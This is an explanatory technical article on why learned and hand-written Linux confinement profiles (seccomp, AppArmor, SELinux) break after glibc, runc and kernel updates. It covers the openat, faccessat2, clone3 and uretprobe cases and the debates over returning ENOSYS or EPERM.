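# Learned confinement profiles breaking after software updates

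## What is a learned confinement profile, and why can an update break it?

A confinement profile is a list of the operations a program may perform, which the operating system enforces. Administrators use profiles to limit the damage from attacks. If an attacker takes over a web server, the server can still do only what its profile permits. One common way to write a profile is to run the program, record what it does, and permit exactly that. The result is a learned profile, which covers only what one version of the program did on one machine during the recording. A later version may need an operation that the old one never performed. The operating system then blocks a legitimate request, and the program fails. Permissions for AI agents can become outdated in a similar way, because an agent's tools and model change after someone has approved what it may do.

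### System calls and the C library

To open a file or contact another machine, a program must make a system call, which is a numbered request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). Most programs do this indirectly by calling a function in the C library, which chooses the system call. On Linux that library is usually glibc, the GNU project's version; musl is a smaller alternative.

The system calls a program makes depend partly on its C library. In *Loupe* (2023), a study of which system calls applications really need, a program that only prints "Hello, world!" made 28 system calls with glibc and 11 with musl, and the two lists had only six kinds of call in common. To print the text, glibc used `write` and musl used `writev`. A library can also change which system calls its functions make from one release to the next. *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* (Kerrisk,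 2017) added the example of glibc's `open` function to the Linux manual. This function made the `open` system call in older versions of glibc and has made `openat` since version 2.26. A program's system calls can therefore change while its own code stays the same.

### Seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux

Seccomp filters these numbered system calls. For each call, the kernel passes a small filter program the call's number, the processor architecture and up to six argument values, according to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*. The filter can allow the call, log it and let it through, return an error without executing it, or kill the process. It receives a file name only as a memory address, which it cannot follow, so it can permit or refuse `openat` but cannot permit it for one directory only.

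AppArmor can, because its rules name files by their full path. (Some other rules, such as those for signals, can name the label of the process at the other end.) In enforce mode, AppArmor denies any access the rules do not grant, returns an error and writes a log entry. Ubuntu's guide to debugging profiles includes such an entry for `slapd`, a directory server. It shows that the server requested read, write and memory-map access to a database file under `/var/lib/ldap`, and that AppArmor denied only the mapping.

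When SELinux decides whether to allow access, it checks types, which are labels on processes and files, rather than paths. In the example from Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, the Apache web server runs with the type `httpd_t`, and a rule lets that type access files of type `httpd_sys_content_t`, the usual type under `/var/www/html/`. Files in `/tmp` normally have the type `tmp_t`. No rule lets `httpd_t` access `tmp_t`, so Apache cannot access those files.

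All three can work by default-deny, meaning the kernel refuses anything the list leaves out. A seccomp filter can instead list the forbidden calls and allow the rest, but Linux man-pages strongly recommends against that, because the filter would allow any dangerous call added to the kernel until someone updated the list. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven developers write seccomp filters, and one made the same objection to deny-lists: "It could work today but it won't work tomorrow." Allowlists also go out of date, and then they block things they should allow.

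### From a log to an allowlist

AppArmor's *aa-genprof* (2024) is a tool for learning profiles. It puts the program's profile into complain mode, in which the kernel logs violations without blocking them, and prompts the user to start the program and use its functions. The tool then reads the log and presents the violations one at a time, and the user decides which to turn into rules. The user repeats the cycle until the program runs without new violations, and the tool switches the profile to enforce mode. An older Novell manual warns that running the program to collect violations can take days or weeks when the user does it outside the tool.

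For seccomp, the procedure can run without a human. In *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017), Wan, Lo and colleagues applied it to containers, which are groups of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine. They ran a test suite against each container, traced the container's system calls, and used a script to turn every name in the trace into an "allow" rule. Any other call returned an error. The lists for eight popular containers had 66 to 105 entries, and each stopped growing within two minutes.

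But a trace records more than the program's own system calls. The simplest container examined prints one message and exits, and its list has 24 system calls. Docker, the software that starts the container, made 22 of them during setup.

### Two ways to be wrong

Let P be the set of operations recorded from version 1 of a program under some workload W, and let N2 be the set of operations that version 2 needs. "Version 2" here means the whole arrangement after the update, including the libraries and the kernel. The profile can then be wrong in two directions:

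- False denials are N2 minus P, the operations the new version needs and the profile blocks.
- Excess permissions are P minus N2, the operations the profile allows although the new version has no use for them.

Alhindi and Hallett gave their developers a 115-line C program that checks whether a port on a remote server is open, writes the result to a log file, and renames the log when it gets too big. Once running, it needs ten system calls: `openat`, `write`, `close`, `connect`, `socket`, `rename`, `clock_nanosleep`, `newfstatat`, `lseek` and, for stopping after an error, `exit_group`. Suppose a recording caught all ten, and then a library update, invented for this example, made the program rename files with `renameat2` and look up file sizes with `statx`.

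| Set | Operations |
|---|---|
| In both P and N2 | `openat`, `write`, `close`, `connect`, `socket`, `clock_nanosleep`, `lseek`, `exit_group` |
| N2 minus P (false denials) | `renameat2`, `statx` |
| P minus N2 (excess permissions) | `rename`, `newfstatat` |

The program can no longer rotate its log, and an attacker who takes over the program can use two calls that it never makes itself. Comparing counts would not reveal either problem, because the profile has ten entries and the program needs ten operations.

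The same subtraction works on the "Hello, world!" traces measured in Loupe, although they reflect a change of library rather than an update. A profile learned with glibc and applied to the musl build would produce three false denials, including the `writev` that prints the message, and seven excess permissions.

False denials are easier to notice than excess permissions. A false denial usually produces an error message or a log entry, and somebody complains. An excess permission produces neither, because the kernel does not log the system calls that a seccomp filter allows. An organisation that fixes profiles only when something breaks will therefore keep adding permissions and have no prompt to remove any.

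What a program "needs" is also less clear-cut than the set notation suggests. When the Loupe study made individual system calls fail, or faked their success, seven server applications could on average still pass their test suites with 46% of their calls treated this way. Redis, a database, keeps running if it cannot find out how much memory the machine has, because it uses that number only for a debugging log. A trace does not show which calls are essential, and a logged denial does not prove that anything important broke.

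Updates probably change few of the system calls a program uses in any given year. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (2026) reports that the number of Linux system calls grew by 26.7% over 14 years. The Loupe researchers ran the same old release of the web server nginx with a glibc from 2003 and one from 2020. It used 48 system calls with the older glibc and 51 with the newer, eight of which they regarded as new. (They had to run the older one in 32-bit mode, so the comparison is imperfect.) They concluded that usage is fairly stable. Eight additions in 17 years is few for their purpose, building new operating systems that can run existing programs, but it is a bigger concern for a default-deny list, where a single missing entry can stop a program from starting.

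### Changed behaviour or incomplete training?

A denial that appears after an update may not be caused by the update. One of Alhindi and Hallett's developers ran the program under `strace`, which prints each system call as it happens, and had ChatGPT write a filter from the output. The filter worked for a few rounds and then broke the program, although nobody had updated anything. The program had tried to rename its log when the log reached its size limit, which hadn't happened during the short recording. The filter also lacked `exit_group`, which would have shown up only once something went wrong.

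If an update had been installed between the recording and the first full log, almost anyone would have blamed the update, and the log entry would have looked the same.

To separate the causes in theory, let N1 be everything version 1 needs, including anything the recording missed. Incomplete training accounts for the operations that are in both N1 and N2 but missing from P. Changed behaviour accounts for the operations in N2 that are in neither N1 nor P. If the recording of the watchdog program missed `rename` and `exit_group`, the profile blocks `exit_group`, `statx` and `renameat2` after the invented update. Incomplete training explains `exit_group`, and changed behaviour explains `statx`. By these definitions `renameat2` also counts as changed behaviour, but log rotation would have failed even without the update, because the profile blocks the old `rename` too.

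In practice nobody has a complete N1, because that would require exercising every path through the program. An easier check is to run the old version, with its old libraries and kernel, under the same profile and repeat the operation that failed. If the kernel denies it there too, the recording was incomplete.

Incomplete training is common enough that any count of update failures will include some failures it caused. Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, re-ran 15 popular containers under different start-up options and workloads and found on average 16.5% more system calls. Redis needed `fsync`, `fdatasync` and `fadvise64` once clients began reading and writing data, and two further calls when started with Docker's `--init` option. Kang and colleagues describe these variations as ordinary deployment choices, not corner cases.

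Wan and colleagues had reported a much better result, with no false denials in 30 use cases. But the test was easy, because they had already used all nine of its Redis commands in training. They also ran the containers at fixed versions, so the result does not apply to updates. They acknowledge that the use cases do not cover everything the containers can do.

### Learned and curated profiles

Curated profiles are profiles that people write and maintain by hand. Docker's default seccomp profile, for example, is a single list for all containers, which allowed more than 300 system calls and blocked 44 when Wan and colleagues examined it. The AppArmor profiles that Ubuntu ships with its packages are also curated. Curated profiles have many users and public bug trackers, so most of the well-documented breakages involve them. Using those cases as evidence about learned profiles needs justification.

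When an update changes what a program requests, the kernel still compares those requests with a list from before the update, no matter who wrote the list. In his exchange with Kerrisk, Florian Weimer, a glibc developer at Red Hat, objected to both seccomp filters and certain SELinux and AppArmor policies. He argued that separate groups develop the parts of a Linux system, and that filters of this kind rely on coordination between those groups that does not exist.

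A learned list also tends to have less slack than a curated one. If everything on the learned list is also on the curated list, the learned list blocks every operation that the curated list wrongly blocks. A learned list of 76 calls for nginx will usually sit inside a general list of over 300, and it will also fail in cases where the general list would not, such as when the program switches from one long-established call to another. A person writing a filter can add slack on purpose, which a recording does not do. One of Alhindi and Hallett's developers allowed several variants of the same calls in case another C library used them, and ended up with 22 entries for a program that needs ten.

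The argument fails when the learned list allows something the curated one does not. Ubuntu's guide describes a MySQL database that keeps its files in `/home/mysql` instead of the standard directory. The shipped profile blocks this, and Ubuntu does not generally consider that a bug in the profile. A profile learned on that machine would have included the directory. Curators also deliberately leave out some operations that are too dangerous for general use, whereas a purely learned list omits an operation only because no recorded run performed it.

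Curated cases are also a poor guide to how often profiles break. One missing entry in Docker's default profile can break containers on many machines and prompt many bug reports, while a learned profile that fails on one company's server may never be reported publicly. Curated cases are even less useful for judging excess permissions. Wan and colleagues found that popular containers used less than 34% of the system calls Docker's profile allowed, so the profile was far too permissive for any one program even before any update.

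## Why did programs fail under seccomp filters after glibc updates?

A wrapper is a C library function, such as `open`, that makes a system call for a program. The program's author calls the wrapper, but glibc's developers decide which system call it makes and can change it in an update. Most programs load glibc each time they start, so after an update they may make a different system call without being recompiled, and their seccomp filters may have no entry for that call.

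### From `open` to `openat`

In November 2017 Michael Kerrisk, who maintained the Linux manual pages, learned that some of his old code no longer worked on a system with glibc 2.26. The code filtered the `open` system call by its number. Kerrisk traced the failure to a commit by Adhemerval Zanella, a glibc developer, which changed the `open` wrapper to call `openat`.

The effect of such a change depends on the kind of filter. An allowlist that contains `open` but not `openat` stops the program from opening files. A filter that forbids only `open` now lets the program open any file without an error. The same glibc release exposed a fault in the screen locker's filter in KDE, a Linux desktop. A test failed, and Vogt found that the filter did not handle `openat` correctly. He wrote a new test that makes both system calls directly, because a test that used the `open` wrapper in glibc 2.26 would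 exercise only `openat`. Kerrisk's filter and KDE's were both written by hand, and Kerrisk's was only demonstration code.

Kerrisk therefore did not call the breakage serious. He asked glibc's developers not to make such changes lightly, and complained that they gave no reason for this one in the commit message. arnd (2017), in *The inherent fragility of seccomp()*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, supplied a likely reason. glibc has a minimum kernel version, and its developers assume that any system call available on all architectures in that version will work. Newer architectures have `openat` but not `open`, so only `openat` works everywhere.

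Florian Weimer thought such filters were unsuited to Linux, whose parts are developed separately, and wanted glibc to make these changes as often as possible as a reminder of this. He contrasted Linux with OpenBSD, which keeps its components in a single source tree. He also objected that a filter can weaken security by making a program fall back to an older interface with known faults. If the filter blocks `getrandom`, for example, the program may carry on by reading random numbers from `/dev/urandom`, without waiting for the kernel to initialise its source of randomness.

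After Weimer summarized the counterarguments, Kerrisk added a caveat to the seccomp manual page. Besides the `open` example, he noted that the `exit` wrapper calls `exit_group`, that the `fork` wrapper calls `clone`, and that one wrapper may make different calls on different architectures. Filtering `gettimeofday` often has no effect, because many architectures run it without entering the kernel. He also warned that a filter can cause bugs in rarely used code, where testing may miss them. Filter maintainers still have to keep up with changes to glibc.

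One way to prepare is to allow more calls than the program makes today. juliank (2017) did this by hand when he developed the filter for APT, the package manager of Debian and Ubuntu. He explained in a comment on the same LWN article that he had gone through the list of all system calls and picked similar ones together, so wherever he allowed `open` he also allowed `openat`. He still expected the filter to break when the kernel gained a new call.

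### How `test -x` failed in containers

That happened three years later. In 2020 Linux gained `faccessat2`, a system call that checks whether a process may read, write or execute a file. An older call, `faccessat`, does a similar job but accepts no flags, so for some checks glibc had to approximate the kernel's answer. glibc 2.33 therefore tried `faccessat2` first. In many containers this led to the following sequence:

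1. A shell script runs `test -x /usr/bin/gpg` to find out whether it may execute that file. The shell, Bash, calls a glibc function.
2. glibc makes the `faccessat2` system call.
3. The container's seccomp filter does not allow `faccessat2`. The call fails with EPERM, the error "operation not permitted".
4. glibc has code that falls back to the old `faccessat` call, but runs it only after ENOSYS, the error "function not implemented", which a kernel too old for the call would return. It treats EPERM as a final answer and returns it to Bash.
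5. Bash treats the file as not executable, and the script takes the wrong branch.

Lohoff's Ubuntu bug report, *test -x fails inside shell scripts in containers*, includes the traces. Bash's `faccessat` call on the file succeeded with the old glibc, but with the new one `faccessat2` returned EPERM, although the file's permissions let everyone execute it. Dash, another shell, also failed, while mksh and zsh worked. The mksh trace shows that it worked because it looked up the file's details with `newfstatat`, which the filter allowed. When run from Bash, the separate program `/usr/bin/test` gave the right answer, while the built-in `test` command gave the wrong one.

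The filter in the Docker cases was Docker's default profile, which is curated, but a learned filter could have failed in the same way. Suppose someone had traced a container with glibc 2.32 and turned the trace into an allowlist. The list would contain `faccessat`, but after the glibc update the container would call `faccessat2`. If the filter returned EPERM for unlisted calls, `test -x` would fail. Docker's later fix to its default profile would not help this container, because it runs under its own list, which someone would have to edit or relearn.

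### Host, library and image

A container starts from an image, a package of files that includes its own C library. The host machine supplies the kernel and the filter. On a Docker host, the filter depends on Docker's profile, which lists system calls by name, and on libseccomp, a library that translates those names into numbers. Updating the image could therefore break a container even if nothing on the host had changed.

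Docker's developers added `faccessat2` to the default profile around August 2020, but this did not help hosts with an old libseccomp. Weimer (2020), in *libseccomp*, reproduced the failure on Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 7 with a version of Docker that already supported the new call. The installed libseccomp did not support `faccessat2`, so the call still failed with EPERM. The filter worked after he built a newer libseccomp.

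The RHEL 7 kernel did not support `faccessat2` either, but libseccomp still needed its number because the call reaches the kernel only if the filter allows it. The kernel then returns ENOSYS, which triggers glibc's fallback. Users of other hosts compared results in Berrangé's Fedora bug report, *glibc* (2020).

| Host | Docker version | libseccomp version | File tests with the new glibc |
|---|---|---|---|
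| RHEL 7 | 20.10.1 | 2.3.1 | Fail |
| RHEL 7 | 20.10.1 | 2.5.1 | Work |
| RHEL 8.2 | 20.10.2 | Older than 2.4.4 | Fail |
| Fedora 33 | 20.10.2 | Not stated | Work |
| Fedora 33 | 19.03.13 | 2.5.0 | Fail |

On the Fedora host with Docker 19.03.13, libseccomp was new enough, so the profile in that older Docker release probably lacked the entry for `faccessat2`. On the RHEL 7 host, the profile had the entry, but libseccomp was too old to translate it. Relearning the profile would not have helped there, because it would only have added `faccessat2` to the list.

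Later repairs centred on runc, the program that Docker and several other tools use to start containers. From early 2021, new versions of runc returned ENOSYS for system calls newer than any on the profile's list. Updating Podman, an alternative to Docker, did not fix the failure on one SUSE server, but updating runc did. Berrangé found that ordinary jobs on GitLab's build service worked and only those running Docker inside Docker failed, because their image contained an older runc.

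Weimer thought none of this was sustainable. He told the Ubuntu developers that every new system call would need updates to several components just to produce the ENOSYS error.

### Errors far from their cause

Few of the people affected got a message about system calls. Lohoff's image builds stopped with the error that GnuPG, an encryption program, did not seem to be installed, although it was. The script that printed the error had checked for GnuPG with `test -x`. Lohoff suspected a new release of APT. Julian Andres Klode, an APT developer, first marked the report as invalid, because APT no longer needs GnuPG and a system may well lack it. He then noticed that GnuPG was present, tried different versions of glibc, and found that downgrading glibc fixed the problem.

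In *Since glibc 2.33 testing for execute permission does not work*, Hassam (2021) reported a similar false lead on openSUSE. A package failed to install because its script found "neither groupadd nor busybox", although both were on the system. The shell he had used to install glibc still tested permissions correctly because it had the old library in memory, but any new login shell failed.

In Fedora containers, the statistics program R could not find its own directory. Software that uses Autotools, a common set of build tools, would not build on affected hosts because Autotools first tests whether the root directory is accessible.

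False denials are usually easier to notice than excess permissions, but one of the Fedora cases produced no error message. The installation script for systemd, which manages a Linux machine's services, creates `/var/log/journal` only if a test shows that `/var` is writable. The test wrongly failed, so the script didn't create the directory. A user later found that it was missing and traced the problem to the test.

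Many users got their work running again by turning the filter off. People added Docker's `seccomp=unconfined` option to their automated tests on services such as GitHub Actions and Travis CI. This option removes every restriction in the filter, although users only needed to allow one permission check. It worked for running images, but users could not get it to work for building them. The libvirt project instead downgraded glibc inside its containers, and the developers of openSUSE's YaST moved their tests to an older version of the distribution, at the risk of catching new faults late.

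### The workarounds glibc rejected

glibc could have hidden the problem, and for a time Fedora's version did. Fedora had patched glibc in Rawhide, its development release, to fall back after EPERM as well as after ENOSYS. The patch was meant for `systemd-nspawn`, another container tool, and the maintainers withdrew it because they thought that only this tool needed it. Docker containers then broke, which is why Berrangé opened his report. Raj (2021), in *nativesdk-glibc*, later put the same fallback into OpenEmbedded, a system for building Linux distributions for embedded devices, and marked it as inappropriate for glibc itself.

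The trouble with this simple fallback is that EPERM can be genuine. Weimer (2020), in *[RFC] Linux*, pointed out that a security module in the kernel might refuse the access. glibc would then throw away a real refusal and try again with the less accurate method. (In openSUSE's bug report, Fabian Vogt countered that the manual does not list EPERM as a possible error for `faccessat2`, so the case may be rare.)

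Weimer posted an untested sketch of an alternative, in which glibc would probe for a filter. A filter that refuses `faccessat2` by number does so whatever the arguments are, whereas the kernel returns particular errors for bad arguments. After an EPERM, glibc would make the call twice more, once with an invalid file descriptor (the number that identifies an open file or directory) and once with no file name. If both calls also returned EPERM, glibc would attribute the error to a filter and fall back. If either returned a different error, glibc would treat the first EPERM as real.

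He sent the kernel developers a companion proposal the same day. Weimer (2020), in *[PATCH] syscalls*, wanted every new system call to have a harmless way to produce an error other than EPERM, so that programs could probe for filters. He worried that when a security fix needed a new system call, filters would block the call in containers, and the developers might have to find a workaround while the vulnerability was still secret. He preferred to have the argument in public before that happened.

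The kernel developers disliked both ideas. Christian Brauner objected to making a call several times just to find out whether it was available. He blamed the standard for container software, which led filters to return EPERM, and thought people could change it to require ENOSYS. He also doubted that developers would follow the proposed rule. Aleksa Sarai, who worked on runc, thought Docker could fix the problem on its own by adding a profile rule for unknown system calls. Christoph Hellwig called the proposal "completely insane". When Weimer asked whether that included the specific change to glibc, Hellwig (2020) rejected that as well.

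Zanella found the probe fragile and did not want it in glibc, and Weimer's patch went no further. In February 2021, Vorel submitted a version with a single probe, apparently unaware of the earlier discussion (Vorel (2021), in *[RFC PATCH] Linux*). Another developer told him that the consensus was to fix the container software. Weimer added that he and his colleagues did not plan to carry such a patch in their own distribution's glibc either.

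openSUSE's developers had the same dispute among themselves. Andreas Schwab, who maintained glibc there, closed the report as "Not a bug." Vogt replied that the distribution was losing users and test coverage, and that the build services seemed to care little about anything but Ubuntu. Michael Matz feared that a workaround would merely delay the real repair.

The case against the workaround was technically sound. A probe in glibc would not have helped programs that make system calls without going through glibc. Mark Wielaard described the same trouble in valgrind, a debugging tool, which tries `statx` before older calls and fails obscurely when a filter returns EPERM. But the people whose builds failed generally could not update the hosts. By 8 March 2021, an openSUSE developer's jobs on GitHub worked again, but his jobs on Travis CI still failed in the default setup. Fedora users were still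 reporting failures on RHEL 7 in May, when Weimer closed Berrangé's report, saying neither glibc nor the kernel was at fault.

### Sandboxes inside applications

Docker applies its seccomp filter to programs whose developers may never have considered it. Some applications install their own filters, so the same developers write both the program and the filter's system call list, but they still do not control glibc.

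Mozilla writes Firefox's filter by hand. For calls such as `open`, the filter makes the kernel send the process a SIGSYS signal instead of carrying out the call. Firefox's code handles the signal, usually by asking a parent process outside the sandbox to check the request and hand over the open file. Pascutto warned glibc's developers in *Fallout from dlopen() blocking SIGSYS* (December 2019) that one of their patches would break every Firefox release of the previous few years.

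The patch made `dlopen`, a function that loads a library into a running program, block signals during the first part of its work. Firefox uses `dlopen` inside the sandbox to load Widevine, Google's closed-source copy-protection module, because Firefox's developers do not trust the module enough to load it anywhere else. With the patch, `dlopen` would block SIGSYS and then try to open the module's file, which would cause the filter to trigger SIGSYS. Firefox's handler could not run while the signal was blocked, so Linux would kill the process.

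Unlike the `faccessat2` failure, this one happened even though the filter already handled the file calls involved, so relearning the list would not have fixed it. A learned allowlist that only returns errors would not have failed this way because it needs no signal handler.

Weimer explained that glibc sometimes has to block all signals, for instance to keep a program's code from running while the library's data is in an unsafe state. Rich Felker, speaking for musl, criticised Firefox's design for depending on the internals of old glibc versions and thought musl might break it one day too. Weimer revised the patches, and Pascutto thought this would deal with the immediate problem.

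For the longer term, Brauner recommended a newer kernel feature that passes a system call to another process without using signals. Jed Davis, a Firefox developer, thought it could work but would require substantial rewriting, and Firefox also had to run on kernels without the feature. Weimer suggested that in the meantime Firefox could test its sandbox and automatically disable it if it did not work.

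Firefox's filter avoided the EPERM problem for `statx` by returning ENOSYS, which made glibc use its fallback. Weimer warned that this would not always work. A distribution can build glibc for recent kernels only, and the fallback code may then be missing. There is also no fallback when glibc replaces one old system call with another that its oldest supported kernel already has, as it did when it switched from `open` to `openat`.

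GNOME's tracker-miners, which index a user's files for desktop search, run under a hand-written allowlist of system calls. They crashed repeatedly on Ubuntu, and developers fixed the crashes one at a time. Developers had to add an entry to the list whenever glibc switched a function to a different system call or started using one newly added to the kernel.

Emacs, a text editor, ships a default filter that its developers also maintain by hand. In January 2022, after a change to make the filter work with newer versions of glibc, they argued about whether to keep the feature on. Philipp Stephani defended it, writing that the seccomp support itself was not fragile and that only the default filter needed adapting to new C libraries, "maybe a few times per year". He saw no alternative, since a secure filter cannot allow unknown system calls. Zaretskii (2022) replied that the arrangement was "unworkable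 in principle".

Stephani estimated the work for one program whose developers follow glibc closely and can ship the same fix to every user. A company that learns its own filters has to do that work itself for each program it confines.

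## Can a filter tell a new system call from a forbidden one?

An allowlist doesn't record why a system call is missing. Its author may have rejected the call, or the call may not have existed yet. If the list was learned, it's also possible that the call existed but the program didn't make it during the recording. A filter normally returns the same error in all three cases. In Docker's default profile that error was EPERM.

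EPERM is the right error for a forbidden call, but ENOSYS works better for a call newer than the filter's list because it triggers the program's fallback, if there is one. The filter blocks the call either way. Aleksa Sarai argued in *seccomp* (2021), a proposed change to runc, that making EPERM the default had been a "fairly significant mistake". That default made every new system call return an error that glibc could not ignore.

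### Why not always return ENOSYS?

If filters returned ENOSYS for every unlisted call, nobody would need to know which calls were new. Szabolcs Nagy of Arm argued for roughly this in July 2021, in reply to Weimer's request for comments on a change to glibc 2.34. He thought a filter should return a different error only if a user had asked for it.

The trouble comes from calls that a profile allows only in part. Docker's profile allows `clone`, which creates processes and threads, but refuses certain flags. A program that requests a forbidden flag needs a permission error, because ENOSYS would mean that the kernel has no `clone` at all. Sarai warned that glibc could mishandle ENOSYS too.

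Returning a different error in each case is hard because libseccomp, which builds the filter, has one default action for both calls missing from the list and calls whose arguments fail the list's conditions. To return ENOSYS for missing calls and EPERM for forbidden flags, a profile would need extra rules that match exactly the arguments its existing rules don't. Conditions on flags test selected bits of an argument, and libseccomp has no negated form of that test. By Sarai's count, expressing the negation takes 2^n rules for n bits, so a condition on seven flags would need 128.

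Existing profiles also relied on EPERM. Docker had deliberately left some obsolete calls out of its profile and expected programs that made them to get EPERM. Sarai did not think runc could suddenly return ENOSYS from `clone` or `unshare` for everyone with an existing profile.

### runc's rule

Sarai's change puts a short filter, which he called a stub, in front of the one libseccomp builds. Let M be the highest system call number in the filter, and let n be the number of the call a program makes.

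1. If n is greater than M, the stub returns ENOSYS.
2. If n is M or lower and the filter allows the call with these arguments, the call goes to the kernel.
3. Otherwise the program gets the default error, usually EPERM.

The rule relies on kernel developers numbering system calls roughly in the order they add them. A call with a higher number than any in the filter is therefore probably newer than the profile.

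The table below applies the rule to four system calls under three invented filters on x86-64, the usual architecture for PCs and servers. All three filters allow `pidfd_send_signal` (424) and some lower-numbered calls. Above 424, filter A allows nothing, filter B allows only 437 and 439, and filter C allows only 437 and 440.

| Call | Number | Filter A (M = 424) | Filter B (M = 439) | Filter C (M = 440) |
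|---|---|---|---|---|
| `clone3` | 435 | ENOSYS | EPERM | EPERM |
| `openat2` | 437 | ENOSYS | Allowed | Allowed |
| `faccessat2` | 439 | ENOSYS | Allowed | EPERM |
| `process_madvise` | 440 | ENOSYS | ENOSYS | Allowed |

For all four calls, filter A returns the error that a newer glibc needs. Filter B is more permissive than filter A, but `clone3` now fails with EPERM because its system call number, 435, is below 439, the number of `faccessat2`. With filter C, `faccessat2` fails with EPERM, and `test -x` breaks just as it did before the change.

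A reviewer asked Sarai about this combination of 439 and 440. He replied that the behavior was intentional. Profile authors are supposed to write allowlists, so if a list included 440 but not 439, he presumed its author had looked at 439 and found it unsafe. He conceded that this could still cause people problems, but the change at least stopped filters from returning EPERM for every future system call.

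His presumption doesn't hold for learned lists. If a trace contains 440 but not 439, the program didn't call 439 during the recording. Relearning can even cause the next failure. Suppose a company records a container with glibc 2.32 and gets a list with nothing above 424, like filter A. The update to glibc 2.33 causes no trouble under the new runc, because `faccessat2` returns ENOSYS and glibc falls back. If the company relearns the profile anyway, the new list will include `faccessat2` (439). glibc 2.34 then tries to create threads with `clone3` (435). The old profile would have returned ENOSYS and glibc would have fallen back to `clone`, but the relearned profile returns EPERM, so the program can't start a thread.

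runc adds the stub only if the default action is to block. If the default is to log unlisted calls and let them through, as it might be during a recording, a new call reaches the kernel and succeeds. The fallback never runs, so the recorded list may lack the older call. That list will fail on a host with an older kernel, where the program needs the fallback.

M also depends on libseccomp. If a profile lists `faccessat2` but the installed libseccomp doesn't include that name, runc has no number for it, so M stays lower and the call gets ENOSYS. This should have been enough for the RHEL 7 host whose libseccomp was too old for `faccessat2`. But updating libseccomp can also raise M and change the error for other calls, even if nobody has edited the profile.

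In Sarai's tests, the stub added only about ten instructions to a filter of about 900. He presented it as a stopgap. Handling several architectures at once was difficult, and his unit tests found bugs in that part of the stub. In the related discussion, *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*, a user later reported that 32-bit programs were getting EPERM for `statx` although their profile allowed it. Sarai suspected another bug in the same code.

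### Why `clone3` still failed

glibc 2.34, which was in development in the summer of 2021, tries `clone3` first when it creates a thread. If `clone3` returns ENOSYS, glibc uses the older `clone`. It treats any other error as final, so programs could not create threads under a filter that returned EPERM for `clone3`.

Weimer had heard that `clone3` always failed this way in containers on GitHub Actions. He asked whether glibc should drop it from the release, but was reluctant to do so because support for CET, a hardware protection against attacks that hijack a program's control flow, might soon require `clone3`. He could fix a failing GitHub job by turning the filter off. When he tried Ubuntu's own Docker packages, `clone3` caused no problem. The reports came mainly from GitHub Actions and Microsoft's Azure DevOps, which used a custom build of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker.

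Some hosts failed because they had no stub. In August, Weimer warned CentOS developers that containers now needed either a working `clone3` or a proper ENOSYS. Falb (2021) replied in *glibc with clone3 in the CentOS 9 buildroot* that a Fedora 35 image had the problem on CentOS 7 with both Docker 1.13.1 and Podman 1.6.4, which came out before runc's change.

On other hosts the stub was probably present and returned the wrong error. Sarai had told Weimer that a current runc would return EPERM for `clone3` only if the profile had rules for newer calls but none for `clone3`, and that this was not true of Docker's profile. Berrangé then noticed that Docker's profile did contain a higher-numbered call. Weimer found a likely source, a commit by Sarai dated 17 January 2021, two days before he proposed the stub. It updated the profile to the system calls of Linux 5.11, adding `close_range` (436),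 `epoll_pwait2` and `process_madvise`, but not `clone3`.

This would also explain why Weimer could not reproduce the failure everywhere, since the added entries raise M only where libseccomp is recent enough to include the new names. He complained that nobody updating a profile would expect an entry for call 436 to change the error for call 435, and Sarai accepted that the rule for choosing the error was too complicated.

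The explanation may be incomplete, because Berrangé got Docker 20.10.7 working just by giving it the latest profile from Docker's development branch, which he did not expect to help. He also found runc's rule very hard to reason about.

Nagy instead proposed a fixed boundary, with unlisted calls numbered below 403 returning EPERM and the rest returning ENOSYS. Under that rule, `clone3` would have returned ENOSYS whatever else the profile allowed. Profile authors could no longer reject a recent call with EPERM just by omitting it, but most programs would cope with ENOSYS instead. Sarai agreed that this would confuse people less, and he had tried something similar while writing the stub. However, runc gets a finished filter from libseccomp. Adding instructions at the front is easy, but Nagy's rule would require changing the instructions inside the filter that return errors, and perhaps the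 jumps between them.

Docker's fix, proposed by Berrangé, avoided runc's rule by adding an explicit entry for `clone3` that returns ENOSYS. Allowing the call would have weakened the profile, because a program could have used `clone3` to set flags that the profile refuses for `clone`. A seccomp filter can read the flags for `clone` because they are a direct argument, but `clone3` receives only the address of a structure that holds them, and the filter cannot read the memory at that address. When `clone3` returns ENOSYS, glibc calls `clone` instead, and the filter can check the flags there. Gravi and Berrangé (2021), in *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, adapted the fix for the current release series, and it reached users in Docker 20.10.10.

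Even this explicit entry was not portable, because profiles store errors as numbers. ENOSYS is 38 on most architectures, 89 on MIPS and 90 on 64-bit SPARC. Sebastiaan van Stijn later gave Docker's profile separate rules for MIPS so that one saved file would work on both MIPS and other machines.

Learned profiles do not include this fix automatically. A tool that records arguments as well as call names could learn which `clone` flags a program uses and forbid the others. But if someone records the program with glibc 2.34 and no filter, the trace will contain `clone3`. The resulting filter must either allow `clone3` with any flags or return an error, and a tool that only permits the calls it recorded will allow it.

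The problem later recurred with `close_range`. Fedora 36 patched GLib, a general-purpose library separate from glibc, to cope with filters that returned EPERM for that call. Fedora 37 dropped the patch, presumably because its developers expected hosts to have a newer runc by then. GitHub's standard Ubuntu machines still had the fault, and one project worked around it by running its container in privileged mode.

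### Calls that arrive out of order

Sarai knew that system calls are not numbered in strictly chronological order. Kernel developers sometimes add a call out of order or leave numbers unused for several releases. In those cases, the stub returns EPERM for a new call if its number is low enough.

One such call is `uretprobe`, which appeared in Linux 6.11. A uretprobe is a hook that lets a tracing tool run code whenever a function in another program returns. The kernel used to implement it by inserting a breakpoint instruction into the traced program. On x86-64, the developers replaced the breakpoint with a system call, which is faster. After more than one attempt, they numbered the call 467, leaving room for four others that did not make it into the release. Bergmann moved it to 335, a free number in a range specific to x86, in *uretprobe*.

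`uretprobe` has a lower number than many older calls. Any profile with an entry for `pidfd_send_signal` (424) has an M of at least 424, so runc's rule returns EPERM for `uretprobe`, even if the profile predates the call by years.

In January 2025 Eyal Birger reported that programs in Docker containers crashed when someone attached a uretprobe to them. Sarai replied that Docker's profile should be returning ENOSYS for the new call, but his reply does not fit the arithmetic above. He also doubted that ENOSYS would be enough. The error code probably made no difference here, because the kernel inserts the call and the program has no fallback for it.

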